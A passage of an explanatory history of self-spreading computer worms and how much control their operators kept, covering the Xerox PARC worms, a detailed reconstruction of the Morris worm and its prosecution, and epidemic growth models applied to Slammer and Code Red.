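# Self-spreading malware as software that acts without its operator: the Morris worm, Conficker and Stuxnet

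## What is a computer worm, and how can it act without an operator?

A computer worm is a program that runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines. The person or group that writes and releases it, called its operator, may try to direct it afterwards, but the copies don't need direction to keep spreading from machines the operator has never seen. Unless the operator built in a way to reach the copies, nobody can send them new instructions.

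Programmers were experimenting with self-spreading programs by the early 1970s. The wider public learned of them in November 1988, when a Cornell graduate student released the Morris worm, which disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet. Conficker, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows machines. Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, carried code to sabotage industrial equipment. The operators of these three programs kept very different degrees of control over them and lost it in different ways.

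### Worms and viruses

Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, objected to the word "virus", which most of the press used for the Morris worm. He was a computer scientist at Purdue University who had spent the weeks after the attack studying reconstructions of the code, and he distinguished worms from viruses by how they run. A worm "can run by itself" and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines, whereas a virus adds itself to another program and does nothing until somebody runs that program. Some people preferred "virus" because they took worms to be harmless by definition, and this one had done harm. Spafford replied that intent and effect are often hard to judge, so the name should not depend on them. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, also rejected an argument for "virus" by two other analysts, Eichin and Rochlis, who treated the internet as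 a whole as the infected host. He objected that their argument required more knowledge of biology than most computer professionals have.

By then "virus" already had a technical meaning. In 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, showed a security seminar a small program that reproduced itself, and his adviser, Len Adleman, suggested calling it a virus. Cohen's 1984 paper defined a virus as a program that infects others by "modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself". It was almost certainly the first academic work to define the term formally, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*, although Gregory Benford had used the idea in a short story in 1970. Under Cohen's definition, a program that copies itself into other programs is a virus whatever its author intended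 and whether or not it does damage. The words "possibly evolved" allow later copies to differ from the original.

None of these definitions is exact. Fifteen years after the Morris worm, Spafford complained in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that Cohen's formal definition includes compilers and text editors, and he admitted that his own terms lacked precision too. He considered the ILOVEYOU program of May 2000, which spread by e-mail, more of a Trojan horse (a harmful program that a user runs in the belief that it is something else), because each copy ran only when somebody opened it. He put Blaster, a program of August 2003, in the same class, but he seems to have been mistaken. Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, describe Blaster as breaking in through a network service, after which the victim machine fetches the rest of the code. This requires no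 action by a user. Weaver and colleagues say that the line between worms and viruses is not sharp, and their own examples of worms include several that a user has to open.

### The cycle of infection

Every worm finds another machine, enters it, copies itself onto it and starts the copy, which then repeats the same steps.

The simplest way for a worm to find another machine is scanning, which means trying network addresses, in order or at random, until one answers. A worm can also read the addresses of other computers stored on the machine it is running on. Weaver and colleagues describe other methods, in which the worm works through a list of victims that its operator prepared before releasing it, queries a public directory of servers, or waits for other machines to contact it. When they wrote, they had not seen a worm outside the laboratory that used a prepared list or a directory.

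A worm usually enters a machine through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider into a system. An exploit is a means of using that flaw, and a worm carries ready-made exploits with it. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, so the exploit no longer works on a patched machine, though others might. Some worms also guess passwords or use permissions that one machine already grants to another.

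A worm may copy itself in one step or two. In a two-step copy, the exploit delivers only a small piece of code, which connects back to the infecting machine and downloads the rest.

A worm needs a person, if at all, only to start each new copy. The fastest worms attack a service that is always running, so their code runs almost as soon as it arrives. Others wait for a scheduled job, or for the user to log in or restart the machine. The slowest need a user to open them, so they are disguised as something the user is likely to open. The Melissa e-mail worm, for example, came as an important message from somebody the recipient knew. The person who opens the attachment is a victim who doesn't know it contains a worm. Once the first copy is running, the operator has nothing to do at this or any other step.

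### The operator's four tasks

An operator may want a worm to do more than spread. A worm's payload is whatever else it does on a machine, such as relaying spam or flooding a website with traffic. According to Weaver and colleagues, by far the most common payload is none, or one that does not work. They explain that a bug in the spreading code usually stops a worm, whereas a worm with a bug in its payload spreads as well as before. The worms people encounter are therefore those that can spread, whether or not their payloads work.

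After releasing a worm, an operator might still care about four tasks: choosing targets, timing the payload, updating the program and stopping it. For each task, the operator can write a rule into the program in advance so that it does the task itself, send it orders later, or make no provision, in which case nobody does the task. A single worm can combine these approaches. For example, its operator might program it to find targets by random scanning, fix the payload's date in the code, send updates later, and make no provision for stopping it.

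To keep control of any task after releasing a worm, an operator needs a way to reach the infected machines. The channel that carries the operator's orders or updates is called command and control, and a set of infected machines that can take such orders is a botnet. The channel also gives defenders something to attack. Weaver and colleagues describe a worm design that spreads from machine to machine but gets its updates from one central site. If somebody takes that site offline, the updates stop but the worm keeps spreading.

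Sometimes a worm's operator has no channel to it. A system protected by an air gap has no network connection to the internet, so a worm that crosses the gap, for instance on a USB stick, must carry most of the rules it will need, because the operator cannot count on sending more.

A worm may fail to stop even when its operator has planned for it to. A kill switch is a condition that, when met, makes a worm stop spreading or acting, and the simplest kind is a date. The first version of Welchia, a 2003 worm, used a date to shut itself down early in 2004, and a second version came out that February to run for three more months. Szor (2005), in *Strategies of Computer Worms*, reports that many other worms have bugs in the code that should end them, so they never stop. He also often found worms that someone other than the original operator had altered to remove the planned end, so that they would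 run forever.

### Self-copying programs before 1980

The theory of self-reproducing machines is older than computer networks. In lectures in the late 1940s, which Arthur Burks edited for publication in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. His design had three working parts and a written description. The first part builds whatever the description specifies, the second copies the description without acting on it, and the third runs the other two in turn and places the copy inside the new machine. If the description is of the whole machine, the result is a second machine that can do the same, and nothing in the design limits the number of offspring. A computer program can reproduce more simply because its own code can serve as the description.

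The number of copies first mattered in practice on the ARPANET, the research network from which the internet grew. Bob Thomas, of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote a program called Creeper in 1971, according to OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) says Creeper would start to print a file on one machine, stop, find another machine with the same operating system, move there with its files, and continue. The paper warns that its history may not be fully accurate. This version of Creeper ran on one machine at a time, so there was only one copy to find. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then made a version that sometimes left a copy behind, and a companion program, Reaper, that travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. The stakes were low, since no more than 28 machines on the network ran the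 right operating system and Tomlinson needed their operators' permission to run the program there.

The name "worm" comes from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a programmer releases a "tapeworm" into a computer network. The tapeworm adds to itself as it travels, until its author no longer knows what is in it. It also replaces any part that somebody destroys, so the only way to kill it is to demolish the network. Shoch and Hupp quoted the passage at the start of their paper. They found the idea a little disturbing and quite beyond what anyone could make at the time, but they had already seen a small part of it happen in their own building.

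### The Xerox PARC worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where an Ethernet network connected more than 100 Alto computers. Many of these were idle at night, running a memory test. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use the idle machines as if they were one large computer, so they needed a program that could gather free machines and release them afterwards. They called the whole computation a worm and the program on each machine a segment. In the simplest design, every segment stored the number of machines the worm should have.

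The worms spread without breaking into machines, because an Alto could not be seized through the network and had to accept a request to restart. A segment started at its own address and worked upwards, querying each machine in turn to find out whether it was free. If a machine was idle, its memory-test program replied that it was free. The segment then sent a request for the machine to restart from the network and load its new program from the segment. The new segment then looked for the next machine. Shoch and Hupp left out any code for writing to disks, so that people could trust the worm not to alter a disk they had left spinning in an idle machine.

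To keep a worm at its proper size, each segment regularly sent its status to all the others. A worm with n segments needed n(n − 1) messages a round, or 6 for three machines and 9,900 for a hundred. This method suited the worms of three or four machines that Shoch and Hupp often ran. If a segment stopped reporting for some time, the others removed it from their lists and assigned one machine to find a replacement. Shoch and Hupp built several applications on this mechanism. One worm showed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, another was an alarm clock that rang the user's telephone, and a third tested the network connections among up to 120 machines.

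One night, early in the experiments, the researchers left a small worm running to test the mechanism. In the morning they found that dozens of Alto computers had crashed. If somebody restarted one, it ran its memory test briefly before the worm took it over, loaded its program and crashed it again.

Shoch and Hupp could only guess at the cause, but they suspected that a copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran properly. If so, the rule for maintaining the worm's size would have spread the crashes. Each time a new segment crashed, the worm had too few segments and looked for another machine, which then crashed too. The program did limit the worm's size, but it counted only working segments, so the limit did not cap the number of crashed machines.

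Shoch and Hupp could not tell which machines still held live segments. The building was large, and some of the machines were in rooms that were locked that morning. But out of what they describe as an "ill-formed but very real concern", they had built an emergency stop into the worm. From a separate control program they sent a special packet (a short message on the network) that told every running segment to stop, no matter what else it was doing. All worm activity ceased. By their final count, 100 machines had already crashed. An Alto with no program running cannot be restarted over the network, so somebody had to walk to each one.

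Shoch and Hupp also found that a worm could grow beyond its intended size without any corrupted copies and with every segment working as written, if a network fault made a running segment appear dead. For example, a worm might have two segments at opposite ends of a cable, with a repeater (a device that passes the signal along) between them. If somebody unplugs the repeater, each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as dead and starts a replacement. When the repeater is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each, running on four machines instead of two. A link that carries messages in only one direction has a similar effect, because the segment that receives no reports looks for a replacement while the other, which still receives them, does nothing.

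The difficulty remained whether the rule acted quickly or slowly. A fast-reacting worm would replace a segment after one lost message, then have to remove the surplus segment if the old one was still there. Slower worms ran with fewer segments than intended, and some gradually lost them all.

Two kinds of remedy helped. First, the segments exchanged more information and checked it more carefully, and a segment that kept having trouble receiving reports would treat itself as faulty and shut down. Second, a separate program called the "worm watcher" monitored the network, logged what each segment did, and could shrink a worm or shut it down if it grew past certain limits. After the initial test period, the worms ran without fault until somebody deliberately stopped them, and one ran for more than a month. When a large test ended, 120 machines would all request their memory-test program from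 the same server at once, which was more than it could handle, so each machine had to wait for a roughly random time first.

Shoch and Hupp called controlling growth the biggest problem in managing worms. They did not claim to have solved it, and wrote that they still did not fully understand how the unstable worms came to grow. Of the four tasks, they let the program choose the machines and kept the job of stopping it for themselves, until they shared that job with the watcher. Both arrangements relied on the machines being in one research centre, their users having agreed to the experiment, and the stop packet being able to reach every live segment. The operator of a worm that breaks into strangers' machines across the internet can rely on none of these conditions, and has to build any means of stopping the worm into its code before releasing it.

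## Why did the Morris worm overload the machines it entered?

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell when he started work on his worm in October 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling in his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he planned for the program to spread across the national network, use little of each computer's time and escape notice, and so show how weak the network's security was. Morris knew that several copies on one computer would slow it down and give the worm away, so he wrote a rule to prevent that. The rule failed within hours, and some machines were soon running so many copies that they could do no other work, while others crashed.

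Spafford worked out how the worm overloaded machines from three reconstructions of the program, which differed only in minor details. He thought the worm's author knew a good deal about networks but was an "inexperienced, rushed, or sloppy programmer".

### How the worm found and entered machines

The worm could run only on Sun 3 and VAX computers using versions of the Unix operating system derived from Berkeley's. When a copy started, it collected the names and addresses of other computers. It looked up the machine's network connections and gateways (machines that join one network to another) and read files in which administrators and users had named other computers they used. It could also generate addresses that were likely to exist on another network. It then shuffled its lists and began to attack.

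Morris picked no targets after the first machine. Each copy of the worm found new ones by following a rule he had written, so its targets depended on where it was running. A copy on a well-connected computer had many more machines to attack than a copy on an isolated one.

Each copy of the worm tried up to three ways into a target and stopped at the first that worked. It began with remote login, which let a Unix machine accept users without a password from any machine it listed as trusted. Next it tried finger, a service that gives out information about a computer's users. Finger accepted more input than it had room for, and the surplus overwrote part of its working memory. The worm's version of this attack worked only on the VAX. At Spafford's request, three Purdue graduate students wrote a version for the Sun 3 in less than three hours, and he could not explain why Morris had not done the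 same. Finally the copy tried sendmail, the program that handled mail on most of these systems. Sendmail had a testing option that let a sender supply instructions in place of a recipient's address, and many suppliers and administrators had left it available.

The worm copied itself in two steps, whichever way it got in. It first sent a 99-line program, which the victim machine compiled (translated into a form it could run). That program then fetched the rest of the worm.

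Between rounds of attacks, a copy guessed passwords. Unix systems kept every user's password in scrambled form in a file that anyone on the machine could read. A copy could scramble a guess the same way and compare the result with the file, without trying to log in. It started with obvious guesses, such as the user's own name, then tried a built-in list of 432 words, and finally the dictionary stored on the machine. Some sites told Spafford that these guesses quickly broke more than half of their passwords. When a guess was right, the copy looked for other computers where that user had an account and tried to enter them too, because people often reuse passwords.

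The worm ran in an endless loop. After a copy ran out of passwords to guess, it kept trying to infect the remaining machines on its list. It also regularly replaced itself with a new process, which made it harder to spot. Because Unix lowered the priority of programs that had been running for a long time, restarting also let the copy keep competing with users' own work for processor time. Each additional copy on a machine repeated the same guesses.

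### The limit on copies

To limit the number of copies on a machine, a new copy checked whether another was already running there by trying to connect to a fixed local address where an earlier copy would be listening. If one answered, the two confirmed that they were both copies of the worm and exchanged random numbers, and the sum determined which one would quit. If this had worked every time, only one copy would have remained on the machine, however many arrived.

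The losing copy set an internal flag but quit only when it was some way into its list of 432 words. By then it had tried the obvious password guesses on every account, and it had kept attacking other computers. Spafford thought the delay was deliberate, meant to let each copy spread further before it quit. The shuffled lists support this view, since two copies trying the same words in different orders would together cover more of them.

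The worm also had a coding error. While guessing passwords, a copy was supposed to pause after every ten accounts and listen for other copies. The counter for those pauses never advanced, so the copy went through all the accounts without listening. The last stage of guessing, which used the machine's own dictionary, had no pauses.

One copy in seven skipped the check for other copies and didn't listen for them either, so nothing in the program could make it quit. Spafford called these copies "immortal", although restarting the machine did remove them. He supposed that Morris wanted to defeat an obvious defence, in which an administrator runs a fake copy that answers each new copy and makes it quit. The Second Circuit gives the same reason.

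A copy also ran indefinitely if anything went wrong while it checked for other copies. On a heavily loaded machine, copies could fail to connect to each other, and some of those then kept running indefinitely. The limit on copies was therefore least reliable on the machines that already had too many.

The worm overloaded machines partly because many copies reached each one. Each copy recorded which computers it had infected so that it would not attack them again. It did not pass this record to new copies, so they attacked computers that others had already infected. After 12 hours, a copy also deleted its entries for all the computers it had marked as infected or immune, and could then attack them again.

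Spafford also blamed the main loop. The program was meant to infect at least one new machine on each pass. If it failed with gateways and distant computers, it tried the local network, and once it had run out of gateways it would do this on every pass. He expected this to make the number of copies on a local network grow exponentially. But elsewhere in the same analysis, he describes a bug that made the routine for attacking local machines stop immediately, so it never infected any. The two accounts cannot both be right. The loop may have run the routine on each of these passes without ever infecting a local machine through it.

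Local machines did reinfect each other. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1988), written by members of the MIT team that analysed the worm, reports that it entered one workstation at the MIT Statistics Center through a guest account with a weak password, spread to every machine in the centre and kept coming back as staff removed it. The worm could have spread between those machines through trusted logins and guessed passwords even if its routine for local attacks was broken.

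### Seventy arrivals on one machine

Suppose 70 copies arrive at one machine. Under the one-in-seven rule, about 10 of them skip the check and stay until somebody restarts the machine. If every check among the other 60 works, they eventually reduce themselves to one. That leaves about 11 copies on the machine, though Morris wanted only one.

A few arrivals were enough to defeat the limit. The chance that all of the first five copies would make the check is (6/7)⁵, or about 46 per cent, so by the fifth arrival a machine more likely than not had a permanent copy. The number of permanent copies also had no ceiling, and 700 arrivals would leave about 100. A smaller fraction than one in seven would have delayed the overload but not prevented it, because permanent copies would still have accumulated as long as new copies kept arriving.

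In the Second Circuit's account, by contrast, the worm checks for an existing copy before it copies itself, and when the answer is yes, it copies itself only every seventh time. Seventy arrivals would leave about the same number of permanent copies under either account. But in the court's version the copies that hold back put almost no load on the machine, whereas in Spafford's they are already running when they check, and those that lose go on guessing passwords for some time before they quit. Spafford's account is the better guide to what the program did, because he had reconstructions of the code, while the court was summarising the facts of a trial in a paragraph.

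The court adds that Morris was counting on restarts to keep copies from accumulating. Shutting a computer down killed any copies on it, and a typical computer was shut down every week or two. This would have worked if copies had arrived as rarely as he expected, but they arrived far more often. One machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago recorded more than 225 attempts to infect it through finger between midnight and 7:30 in the morning, or about 30 an hour, all from computers at Cornell. If each attempt had delivered a copy, the machine would have gained about four permanent copies an hour, and more than 700 by the end of a week.

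In his later paper, Spafford called the one-in-seven rule "likely the primary cause" of the overload. The rule explains why copies stayed on a machine, but it did so much harm only because many copies kept arriving, since none had information about what the others had already done. Morris had tried out parts of the worm beforehand, and Cornell's mail logs show that somebody was testing the sendmail attack from 19 October. Morris could not have learned from testing a break-in method how often thousands of copies would meet, and Spafford conceded that testing more than the separate parts would not have been simple.

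### The message to Berkeley

Morris's program contained one piece of code that might have let him track where the worm had gone. In about one of every 15 infections, the new copy was supposed to send a single byte to a particular computer at Berkeley. But the code set up the connection for one network protocol and tried to send the byte using another, so it never sent any.

Spafford offered two explanations for the one-byte messages that the worm was written to send to a Berkeley machine. Morris may have meant to run a monitoring program on that machine, perhaps after breaking into an account there. The byte carried no information, but the message would have shown the address of the computer that sent it. Nobody found such a program, however, and the code may have been there only to throw suspicion on people at Berkeley. Eichin and Rochlis called the messages a red herring. Their group believed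 for a while that it could see the messages going out and replies coming back, until a colleague searched recorded traffic from an infected part of MIT's network and found nothing unusual.

According to the ruling in his case, Morris had permission to use computers at Berkeley, so he might not have needed to break in. This slightly favours monitoring, though the ruling does not specify whether this machine was among them. Even if the code had worked, it would only have sent information from the worm to Morris. With one message for about every 15 infections, he could have estimated how far the worm had spread, but he still could not have sent it instructions.

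### From release to cleanup

The worm ran on a machine at Cornell just after 5 pm Eastern time on Wednesday 2 November and infected a second Cornell machine at 5:04, according to the logs. This may have been a last test. The Second Circuit found that Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, and a public-access machine at MIT was infected by about 6 pm. Stanford discovered copies at 9 pm. An hour later the worm entered a gateway at Berkeley, where two staff members noticed the unusual load.

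The worm entered a gateway at the University of Utah at 11:49 pm, and within an hour about 100 processes were waiting to run. Fewer than ten was normal at night for a machine of that kind. Princeton's main computer crashed when 68 processes were waiting.

By then Morris knew that the worm was copying itself much faster than he had planned. He could not recall it, only tell other people how to keep it out, so he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who posted an anonymous warning to a network mailing list at 3:34 on Thursday morning. The warning said there might be a virus loose on the internet and listed three precautions, one each for sendmail, finger and a remote-execution service. This information was valuable because most of the people fighting the worm did not learn that it was using finger until that evening.

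Hardly anyone received the warning in time. The Second Circuit says that the network route was clogged, and Spafford blames the load on both the network and the machines for a delay of "well over 24 hours". According to Eichin and Rochlis, the message sat at one relay computer for 20 hours and took six more to reach MIT. But the time stamps they print beside this account suggest that it arrived just before 6 am on Saturday, more than 50 hours after Sudduth sent it. On any of these figures, the overload had blocked the worm author's only attempt to limit the damage. Even prompt delivery might not have been enough, since the message came from a false address and ended with the hope that it was all a hoax.

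Defenders had the same trouble with their own messages. Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out the first remedy shortly before 6 am on Thursday, with a patch for sendmail and a suggestion to rename the Unix programs that the worm used to assemble itself on each new machine. Renaming them also blocked ways in that nobody yet understood. At 7:30, Spafford found his machines at Purdue so overloaded that he could not read his mail, including Bostic's message. He thought an old hardware fault was to blame and asked for a restart. He read Bostic's message at 8:18 and forwarded it, but his warning did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 pm. Edward Wang, at Berkeley, had worked out the finger attack by about 8 am and sent an explanation to his colleagues, who did not read it for more than 12 hours.

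A site that installed only the sendmail patch was open to attack through finger and trusted logins. At 2:50 that afternoon, Purdue found that the worm had re-entered machines with patched sendmail. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over 12 hours that the patch was not enough but had not told anyone else. Some sites disconnected themselves from the network, and the Defense Communications Agency closed the links between the military network and the ARPANET. These measures blocked both copies of the worm and the instructions for removing them.

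Purdue's own remedy was simpler. The worm had to create a file with a particular name on each machine, so a directory that already had that name would stop it. Spafford's first analysis puts this discovery at about 7 pm on Thursday, but in his later chronology the staff confirmed it at 9:20 pm, after repeated attempts. The chronology is probably more accurate because it follows the day hour by hour. Berkeley sent out patches for sendmail and finger the same evening, but the first batch arrived corrupted and many sites did not get the patches until Friday.

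Most machines were back on the internet by Tuesday 8 November. Monitors kept recording infection attempts until early December, apparently from copies still running a month after the worm's release. Morris's limit only restricted the number of copies on each machine. He had included no kill switch, so the worm kept spreading until people had cleaned or protected enough machines one by one.

### The figure of 6,000 machines

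The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet. It began with a Thursday evening interview in which two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller, told a Boston television crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 per cent of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis call the 10 per cent "a pure guess", though a reasonable one at the time. Reporters applied that percentage to the whole internet. Some explained the calculation, but many reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

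The number then appeared in official records. The published summary of *Computer Security* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, states that the worm infected "up to 6,000 computers". In the report itself, GAO wrote more cautiously that the worm had "reportedly" done so. Neither version adds evidence for the guess.

MIT was a poor sample in any case. The share of infected machines varied widely between sites because the worm could run on only two kinds of computer. It attacked the University of Pennsylvania at least 210 times without finding a vulnerable machine, and Ohio State was unaffected. At one centre of SRI International, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines and found the worm had infected between a third and a half of them.

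Other estimates are lower or give a range. Hayes (1990), in the magazine *UnixWorld*, put the figure at as many as 3,000 machines. Spafford wrote soon after the event that the worm had affected less than 5 per cent of machines, which would be fewer than 3,000, but in his 2003 retrospective he gave a range of 3,000 to 6,000 without explaining the change. A few thousand is about as precise as the evidence allows, and 6,000 is best read as the top of the range.

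The number of infected machines is also an imperfect measure of the harm. The GAO found that the worm used up computing time and staff time but did no permanent damage. The Second Circuit put the cost of dealing with it at $200 to more than $53,000 per site, and Hayes cites one estimate that the whole cleanup took 8,000 working hours.

### What Morris intended

The code contains nothing that would destroy data. The worm wrote to a computer's disk only to install itself, sent out no information except its own program, and used the passwords it guessed only to reach more machines. It took no special advantage of an administrator's password, which would have given it control of the whole computer. Spafford thought the worm's author could easily have added destructive commands, and inferred that, unless the release was premature, he did not intend immediate damage. The GAO likewise concluded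 that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread harm.

Morris nevertheless worked hard to keep people from finding, stopping or studying the worm. Each copy disguised itself as an ordinary Unix command program, deleted its files from the disk once it was running, and kept its text scrambled. It also stopped Unix from saving the usual record if it crashed, which an investigator could have examined. Spafford thought an accidental release unlikely because the worm needed a complicated set of instructions to start, and the MIT group also told the press that the release did not look like an accident.

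This evidence fits the plan the court later described, which was to spread widely and secretly without doing harm, but does not prove it. The part of the program that fetched files had room for 20 but used only three, which led some people to suspect that a larger version would follow. Spafford thought the limits on copies suggested that the author had failed to understand how his program would spread, rather than that he had not cared. That seems right, since somebody indifferent to the load would be unlikely to have written a procedure for copies to eliminate each other.

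Cornell's own inquiry named Morris as the worm's author in February 1989. According to Spafford, it called his actions unethical and contrary to university policy, and held that he should have known from past experience that they were wrong. It recommended a punishment that would not ruin his career, and Cornell suspended him for at least a year. Spafford thought Morris might have meant to clog the internet, and added that comments in the code, reported by the inquiry, "suggested even more sinister possibilities". Spafford does not quote those comments, but they weaken the case for a pure miscalculation. He was writing before the trial and without any statement from Morris, and he objected to people who claimed to know the motive, whether they called the worm a harmless experiment or a prank.

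### Guilt without intent to cause the loss

In 1990 a jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The provision applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or prevents authorised use, causing losses of $1,000 or more in a year. Morris appealed, arguing that "intentionally" applied to the whole offence, so the government had to prove that he meant both to get into the computers and to stop people using them.

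The Second Circuit disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once before the access and once before the harm. In 1986 Congress replaced it with "intentionally" and put that word only before the access. The court also looked at the reason for the change, which was to protect people who get into somebody else's files by mistake, a concern about how a person gets in rather than what happens afterwards.

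Morris had some support from a Senate report, which said the provision was for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and a House report, which called the offence "malicious damage". He also argued that other parts of the Act state a mental requirement twice only because they use two different standards. The court found this plausible, but the argument did not fit the 1984 version of the provision at issue, which had repeated the same standard. The judges gave more weight to the change in wording than to what they called "isolated language" in the reports.

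Morris also argued that he had at most exceeded the access he was allowed, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone on the network could send mail or use finger. The court replied that he had not used the mail program or finger for anything like its intended function. It also quoted the trial judge, who had pointed out that even if Morris had permission to use the first machine, he designed the worm to spread to machines where he had no account.

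Morris did not individually choose the machines his worm entered, and he could not have known which they would be. The court still treated the entries as his own intentional access because he had designed the worm to enter such machines. He had tried to prevent the overload, but that did not affect his guilt for this offence. Once he had intended the entry, the prosecution needed to show only that it had caused enough loss, and the cost at a single site could be many times the $1,000 threshold.

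The ruling does not make an author liable for everything a program does by mistake. Shoch and Hupp's worm at Xerox also crashed far more machines than they had planned for, but the users of those computers had agreed to the experiment. If a worm escaped from a closed test network by accident, the prosecution would presumably still have to show that its author meant it to enter other people's machines, as Morris clearly did. The offence carried up to five years in prison, but he received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. The Second Circuit upheld the conviction.

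## How fast can a worm outrun the people trying to stop it?

Staff at Berkeley sent out the first remedy for the Morris worm about 13 hours after its release, while it was still spreading. Some later worms reached most of their victims before anyone could have written a warning. The time defenders have to respond depends mainly on how many addresses each copy tries per second and how many machines are vulnerable. An equation from epidemiology relates both numbers to the speed of an outbreak.

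### The growth model

Suppose that N machines on the internet have the vulnerability a worm exploits, and that I of them already have the worm. Each infected machine tries s addresses per second, picked at random from the 2³² (about 4.3 billion) that internet addressing allowed at the time. Any one try reaches a vulnerable machine with probability N/2³². At the start of an outbreak, each infected machine therefore infects β others per second on average, where

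β = sN/2³².

Later, more and more tries land on machines that already have the worm. Only a fraction 1 − I/N of the vulnerable machines is left to infect, so the number of infected machines grows at the rate

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

While I is small, the factor in brackets is close to 1, and the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/β seconds (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). The worm never doubles faster than this, but its early spread is hard to notice. Ten doublings take it from one machine to about 1,000, and eight more take it to about 260,000, so someone counting infected machines would see little for more than half of that time. A worm that starts on one machine reaches half of the vulnerable machines after about (ln N)/β seconds. Growth then slows because fewer vulnerable machines are left to find, and going from 50 to 90 per cent takes about as long as three of the early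 doublings.

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted this equation to Code Red, a worm of July 2001, and found that it gave a reasonable first approximation. The equation assumes that every machine tries addresses at the same rate, that any machine can reach any other, and that nobody patches or disconnects anything. It also describes only the average course of an outbreak. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated a worm like Code Red 100 times. After four hours it had infected 55 per cent of the vulnerable machines on average, but a few lucky hits at the start could make it spread faster, so a defender who wanted to be prepared for 95 of the 100 runs had to allow for 80 per cent.

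### Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. It attacked Microsoft's SQL Server database software through a vulnerability that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted about 75,000 infected machines, which they considered a minimum, and estimated that the number of infections doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take one second, during the first minute.

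Those two figures give β = 0.69/8.5, or about 0.08 per second. Each infected machine must have tried about 4,700 addresses per second (s = β × 2³²/75,000). Starting from one machine, the worm would have infected half of the vulnerable machines after about 2.3 minutes and 90 per cent less than half a minute later.

The measured scanning rate was close to this. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), a later article by the same team, estimated that each machine averaged about 4,000 tries per second in the early phase. That rate would produce a doubling time of 8.5 seconds if there were about 88,000 vulnerable machines, which is plausible because 75,000 was a minimum.

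However, the doubling time itself is doubtful. The first report equates doubling every 8.5 seconds with each copy infecting about seven machines a minute, but in the model that rate doubles the total in about 6 seconds. One copy then takes 8.5 seconds on average to infect another machine (1/β), but the total doubles sooner because the new copies start infecting machines too. If seven a minute is correct, half of the vulnerable machines would have had the worm after 1.6 minutes, and each copy would have had to try about 6,700 addresses per second. The measured rate of 4,000 fits the 8.5-second doubling time better, unless far more than 75,000 machines were vulnerable.

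The outbreak soon stopped following the model. If all 75,000 machines had kept up 4,000 tries per second, they would have made 300 million tries per second in total. The actual rate levelled off at about 55 million per second after roughly three minutes, or about 730 per machine if nearly all of them were infected by then.

Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, which could infect a vulnerable machine without waiting for a reply, so bandwidth limited how fast an infected machine could send copies. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, a set of slides on the outbreak, gives rates of about 280 tries per second on a 1-megabit connection and 28,000 on a 100-megabit one. Infected machines behind the same link shared its bandwidth, so each additional copy contributed less than the one before. The model treats the scan rate, s, as a constant, but it fell as the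 number of infected machines, I, rose. Some networks also shut down completely.

According to the slides, Slammer matched the model for about 40 seconds. The 40 seconds presumably began when monitors first detected the worm, since a single copy doubling every 8.5 seconds would have produced only about 26 copies in that time, far too few to fill the network.

This congestion did little to protect the remaining machines. At 55 million tries per second, the worm sent as many packets as there were addresses every 78 seconds. A vulnerable machine that was still reachable had a better than even chance of receiving one in any minute. Slammer infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, while in the model it reached that share in just under three minutes.

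Slammer had no payload, but its traffic alone contributed to cancelled flights, put some of Bank of America's cash machines out of service, and disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Within an hour, many sites were filtering out its packets, which were easy to recognise and used a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that hardly anything critical depended on. The filters relieved the networks but, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues point out, did not limit the spread, because almost every susceptible machine was already infected.

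### Code Red, and faults in the random numbers

Code Red attacked Microsoft's web server software. Its first version appeared around 12 July 2001 and spread slowly because of a mistake in how it chose addresses. Programs generate random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Each copy of Code Red ran 100 search routines, whose seeds were the same on every machine, so all copies tried the same addresses in the same order. Because a new copy mostly tried addresses that earlier copies had already tried, the number of infected machines grew at a steady rate instead of doubling.

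The mistake also made the worm's route predictable. Moore, Shannon and Brown, who were monitoring a research network of about 16.7 million addresses, report in *Code-Red* (2002) that infected machines always tried the same 23 of them. They rebuilt the worm's number generator from its code and got the same 23 addresses. The first three machines to contact the network were not on any of the generated lists, so the researchers concluded that whoever released the worm had broken into those machines to start its spread.

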